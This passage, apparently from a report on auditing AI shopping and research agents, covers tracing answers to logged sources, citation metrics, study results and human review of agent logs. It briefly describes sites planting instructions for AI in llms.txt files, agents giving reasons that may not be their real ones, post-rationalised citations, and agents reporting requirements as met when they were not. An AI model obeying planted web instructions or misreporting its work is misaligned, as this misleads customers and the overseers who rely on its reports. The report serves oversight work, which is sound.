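A second version also lets a site include things that people won't see, as Time did with its ads. Time used the visitor's name to choose what to send, which any site can do without a public Markdown page. A Markdown copy that the product page links to is easier to check than content chosen this way.

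The argument for two versions is that people and agents need different things from a page. Photographs and layout help a customer, but an agent uses fewer tokens without them. Jesus and Morrison measured token savings of up to 80% with Markdown. Some sites also have enough agent traffic to justify the work. *The Web Is Growing a Second Interface* (Salkever, 2026) reports that AI bots made 11.6% of more than 10 million requests to the documentation site of Adyen, a payments company. By contrast, Search Engine Journal reports that only search-optimisation tools accessed the Markdown files on Mueller's own test sites.

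The objection applies strongly to a version that someone writes and updates by hand, but much less to one that the shop generates from its database and tests every night. A separate version is also a poor substitute for fixing a bad page. Mueller calls this approach "technical debt" in another Search Engine Journal report, and people with screen readers would still have to use the bad page. The parts shop should repair its product pages first and add a generated Markdown copy only if its logs show that agents request one.

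### How the agent weighed what it read

Even a perfect view can't show why the agent chose P-1042. Suppose the agent received ten seals with their prices, stock and customer reviews. The customer can read all of this and still not know whether the agent chose the seal for its price or because of one enthusiastic review. The agent can give a reason if asked, but that may not be the real reason.

An operator can investigate by removing the review and running the task again. Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on 66 instructions that sites had published for AI systems in their llms.txt files. Models' answers followed an instruction about 7 percentage points more often when the file contained it. Warning the models not to trust text from websites barely reduced this effect.

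That result is an average over many questions, so it can't explain one particular order. A single rerun without the review isn't conclusive either. In the same study, answers based on two ordinary Chrome copies of a page differed materially in up to 25% of comparisons. If the agent picks another seal in the rerun, a small change elsewhere in its input could be the reason. To estimate how much the review mattered, the operator would have to repeat the task many times with and without it, keeping the rest of the input identical.

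## Tracing an agent's answer back to its sources

An operator who doubts an agent's answer can use the stored records to find which part is wrong and where the error began. Suppose the agent that quoted 35 euros for the pump seal, when the product page listed it at 38, gave this full answer: "Pump seal P-1042 costs 35 euros, including VAT. The shop has six in stock, and the seal fits your D60 dishwasher." The agent cited its `find_part` reply for the price, VAT and stock, but gave no source for the fit.

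### Checking the 35-euro answer claim by claim

1. Split the answer into single claims, each of which could be wrong on its own. This answer has four.
2. Find the record that each claim cites. If the agent cited nothing, search the log for a record that could support the claim.
3. Open the stored copy, not the live page, and check its hash.
4. Decide whether the passage supports the whole claim, including any number, date or condition.
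5. Check whether the source was right and current, using something more authoritative, such as the shop's database.

The fourth step often needs more than a yes or no. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), a study of citation failures, uses a five-level scale because an answer can repeat a claim from the source but drop an important qualifier or reverse the claim's direction.

| Claim | Cited record | Does the record support it? | Was it true on 4 December? |
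|---|---|---|---|
| Costs 35 euros | `find_part` reply | Yes | No, the price was 38 |
| Includes VAT | `find_part` reply | No, it doesn't mention VAT | Yes |
| Six in stock | `find_part` reply | Yes | Yes |
| Fits the D60 | None | No record in the log | Only for machines made after 2019 |

The stored reply contains 35.00, so the agent repeated the price correctly. The reply's catalogue version dates from 28 November, and the shop's price history shows a rise to 38 euros on 1 December. So `find_part` was reading an old copy of the catalogue, a problem the shop has to fix. If the stored reply had contained 38, the agent would have been at fault.

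The agent also made two mistakes of its own. It said the price included VAT without having evidence for this, although it happened to be true, and it left out the condition about the dishwasher's age.

When several agents work on one answer, the operator has to repeat the check at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who is the Agent to Blame?* for three open-source research systems, in which some agents search and summarise and an orchestrator assembles the final report. They compared each faulty sentence with the input of the agent that wrote it. If the sentence matched that input, they moved back to the agent that had supplied it. They took the source text from the stored log instead of downloading the pages again, so paywalls and later edits couldn't distort the result. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in final reports.

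### Citation precision and citation recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support their claims. Citation recall is the share of claims that have support from their citations:

```
precision = citations that support their claim / all citations
recall    = claims their citations support / all claims that need a source
```

Two of the three citations in the agent's answer support their claims, so its precision is 67%. Two of its four claims have support, so its recall is 50%. An agent can raise its precision by citing less. If this one had cited a source only for the stock figure, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 25%.

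Neither number measures whether a claim is true. The wrong price counts as a success in both because the cited record contains it, while the correct statement about VAT counts as a failure. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) also points out that an agent can score well on support while citing the wrong sources. For example, an old forum post that mentions 35 euros would pass the support check as easily as the shop's own reply.

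### Measurements from research agents and AI search

Research agents search many web pages and write a report with citations. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put 303 questions to nine research agents and AI search services in August 2025. *ReportBench* (2025) tested agents on writing academic surveys. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and checked the citations in their reports.

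Two other studies examined AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above Google's ordinary search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) checked 98,020 claims from trending searches. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) checked 12,175 cited statements in answers to health questions.

| Study | System | What the study counted | Supported |
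|---|---|---|---|
| Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 deep research | Citations | 79% |
| Venkit and colleagues | Perplexity deep research | Citations | 58% |
| Venkit and colleagues | GPT-5 web search | Citations | 31% |
| *ReportBench* | OpenAI Deep Research | Cited statements | 79% |
| *ReportBench* | Gemini Deep Research | Cited statements | 73% |
| Onweller and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 (highest) | Citations | 77% |
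| Onweller and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Citations | 48% |
| Onweller and colleagues | OSS-120B (lowest) | Citations | 24% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | AI-Q | Claims needing a source | 59% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | MS-Agent | Claims needing a source | 29% |
| Hirsch and colleagues | TrajectoryKit | Claims needing a source | 7% |
| Xu and colleagues | AI Overviews, trending searches | All claims | 89% |
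| Agnoli and colleagues | AI Overviews, health questions | Cited statements | 47% |

The last two rows describe the same product, and much of the gap between them probably comes from differences in method. Xu and colleagues accepted a claim if any page cited in the overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues required support from a page cited for that statement. The health questions were also longer and harder, and the automated checker was stricter than people. After correcting for that strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate 57%, with a range of 45% to 69%.

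GPT-5's high score in *DeepTRACE* calls for some caution because GPT-5 was also the default judge. Many of the tested models now have successors, so current research agents may do better. But the health test ran in September 2026, so poor citations aren't limited to older models.

A working link is weak evidence that a claim is right. In Onweller and colleagues' test, at least 94% of links worked for 12 of the 14 models. More searching made the citations worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from two to 150, the share of citations that supported their claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

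The size of that drop is uncertain. The researchers' software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it, which may penalise longer reports. They also report using 130 questions, but success rates such as 83.3% and 93.3% are impossible with 130 questions per model, though they could come from 30.

Operators can try passing original passages, instead of another agent's summary, to the agent that writes the answer. When Hirsch and colleagues did this in AI-Q, precision rose from 87.6% to 94.1% and recall from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors were two to four points, so chance could explain part of either gain.

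### Sources that shaped the answer

An agent may retrieve ten pages, cite three and rely on one. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that displayed citations are not a complete record of what a system retrieved. The operator's log can record every page retrieved, but a page in the log may have had no effect on the answer, even if the agent cited it.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation faithful only if it meets three conditions: the model received the document, the document supports the statement, and the document helped cause the statement. Suppose a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It answers from that training, then finds a retrieved page that agrees and cites it. The citation is correct but not faithful, because the page didn't produce the answer. The paper calls this post-rationalisation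 and reports it in up to 57% of citations. That figure is a maximum from 2024, so it isn't a good estimate for today's agents.

The health study is consistent with this explanation. AI Overviews without citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. The model may have answered mostly from memory in both cases, but Agnoli and colleagues couldn't rule out other causes, such as outdated pages.

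### Removing a source and running the task again

*ProvenAI* (2026) proposes testing a source's influence by removing it and seeing whether the answer or its citations change. If the agent stops quoting 35 euros when the operator removes the `find_part` reply, the reply probably supplied the price.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned the fact in training or another source may contain it. If two pages list the price, removing either one may change nothing, even though the agent used both. The operator should then remove them together.

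Changing the source can be more informative than removing it. The operator could replace 35.00 with an unlikely price such as 36.17 and change nothing else. If the new answer quotes 36.17 euros, the agent is taking the price from that reply.

For a choice between products, such as the earlier order that a customer review may have influenced, the operator needs to run the agent many times with and without the review. Suppose the agent picks seal P-1042 in 18 of 20 runs with the review and in 9 of 20 without it. The review makes that choice more likely. But the agent picks the same seal almost half the time without the review, so the operator can't tell from this test whether the review decided the customer's original order.

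Rerunning a task is different from replaying its log. A replay steps through the stored messages and shows what happened. A rerun asks the model for a new answer, which may differ for several reasons:

- The model usually chooses each word partly at random.
- The provider may have updated the model.
- The website may have changed.
- Small rounding differences on the provider's servers can tip a close choice, even with the randomness turned off.

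Search services vary in the same way. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) cites a study that repeated queries and found a 33% inconsistency rate in whether an AI Overview appeared. A rerun is closest to the original run when the operator uses the stored replies instead of the live site and keeps the same model version, settings and tool descriptions. If the provider has withdrawn that model version, the operator has only the replay.

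### How many claims to check

An operator with thousands of answers can estimate the error rate from a random sample. If 1% of all claims were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 claims without a single error would be:

```
0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049
```

If the true error rate were 1%, a random sample of 300 claims would have just under a 5% chance of containing no errors. So if 300 randomly chosen claims contain no errors, the operator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. For error-free samples of other sizes, dividing 3 by the number of claims gives the approximate limit, which is 5% for 60 claims and 0.1% for 3,000. If the 300 claims contain one error, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

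The calculation assumes the claims are independent. Thirty answers based on the same outdated catalogue could all give the same wrong price, so checking one claim from each of 300 answers is better than checking ten from each of 30. Complaints need checking too, but separately from the random sample, because including them would make the error rate look higher than it is.

Hirsch and colleagues' annotators took about ten minutes to check each sentence, because they had to search through everything an agent had received. At that speed, checking 300 claims would take 50 hours and cost $1,750 at the annotators' rate of $35 an hour. Checking a price against one short tool result should take much less time.

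Someone should review every action that is expensive and hard to reverse, because a random sample can easily miss the rare ones. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, five of which are refunds to new accounts. A random sample of 300 actions has only about a 14% chance of including any of those refunds. The parts shop's confirmation rules already require someone to review all five. For routine price and stock questions, a random sample is enough.

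### Automated checkers and human judges

The fixed rules described earlier can check a quoted price against a stored reply. Deciding whether a paragraph supports a sentence is harder, and most of the studies above used a language model for it. The models agreed with people fairly well, but not equally well in every test:

| Study | Agreement between checker and people |
|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 98 of 100 verdicts |
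| Agnoli and colleagues | 81 of 100 statements |
| Hirsch and colleagues | 76% of 50 sentences |
| Venkit and colleagues | Correlation of 0.62 on 100 checks |

Xu and colleagues sampled equal numbers from five categories, then weighted the results by how often each category occurs and estimated the checker's accuracy at 95.6%. Hirsch and colleagues set a harder task, because the checker also had to identify the type of error.

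Human judges aren't always reliable either. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human judges with GPT-4o on 45 systems' answers across 36 topics. Most disagreements concerned partial support. A second person who reviewed the disputed cases agreed with GPT-4o more often than with the first judge. Some of the first judges' mistakes came from not reading the passage carefully.

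An operator can therefore let a model check every claim and have people review the ones it rejects, plus a random sample of those it accepts. Without that sample, the operator won't find the errors the checker misses. In 16 of the 19 disagreements in the health study, people accepted a statement that the checker rejected, so many of its rejections would have wasted a reviewer's time.

### The objection that nobody reads logs

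Most people don't open the sources of an AI answer, so they may not read an agent's log either. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) analysed a month of browsing by 900 US adults, who clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews. In a UK survey described in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), one in four ChatGPT users said they click through to links. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the products differ and the survey didn't measure how often people click.

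People often skip an answer's sources even when asked to judge its accuracy. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI assistants. The students clicked only about 12% of ChatGPT's references, which got the most attention of the nine. Similarly, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described spot-checking rather than full review.

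People can read the log and still miss the error. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 technology company employees. In the first, participants used an agent that displayed its steps and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and made an estimate, and only three of the six participants noticed.

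The second study tested shorter summaries. Participants recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

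For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full log and compared this new display with the original. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the original. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display, so the small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new display (230 seconds instead of 271), but when they missed one, they were also more confident (4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6).

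The design may have added to that false confidence. The researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent reported it as met, even if the report was wrong. An operator who adds a checklist to the display of stored replies should leave each requirement unmarked until something other than the agent has confirmed that it was met.

*From Watching to Steering* (2026) tested 20 people on recorded runs of coding agents. They found errors more effectively and efficiently with a visual display than with the coding program's ordinary log. Coding runs may be easier to check than web research, where a person also has to judge whether the agent missed a better source.

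These results also affect audits. If reviewers catch only 13 of every 24 errors, finding none in a sample of 300 claims puts the true error rate below about 1.8%, not below 1%. Single claims should be easier to check than the long tasks in that study, but an operator can measure the share of errors reviewers catch by adding a few known errors to the sample and counting how many they find.

The objection is strongest against logs that someone has to read every day. In a dispute over the pump seal, one employee has to read only a handful of records once, and has good reason to read them carefully. Programs can check the other records. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 72% of failed runs contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs (about 63% of all failed runs) no agent acted on it. Some of that evidence could trigger an alert, but the study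 didn't test how many failures alerts would prevent or how many false alarms they would cause.

None of the display studies tested alerts on people either, so an operator should start with a few that are easy to run and precise. One could stop an answer if its price doesn't appear in any stored reply. Another could stop an answer if the catalogue version is more than a day old. That second alert would have stopped the 35-euro quote before the customer saw it.
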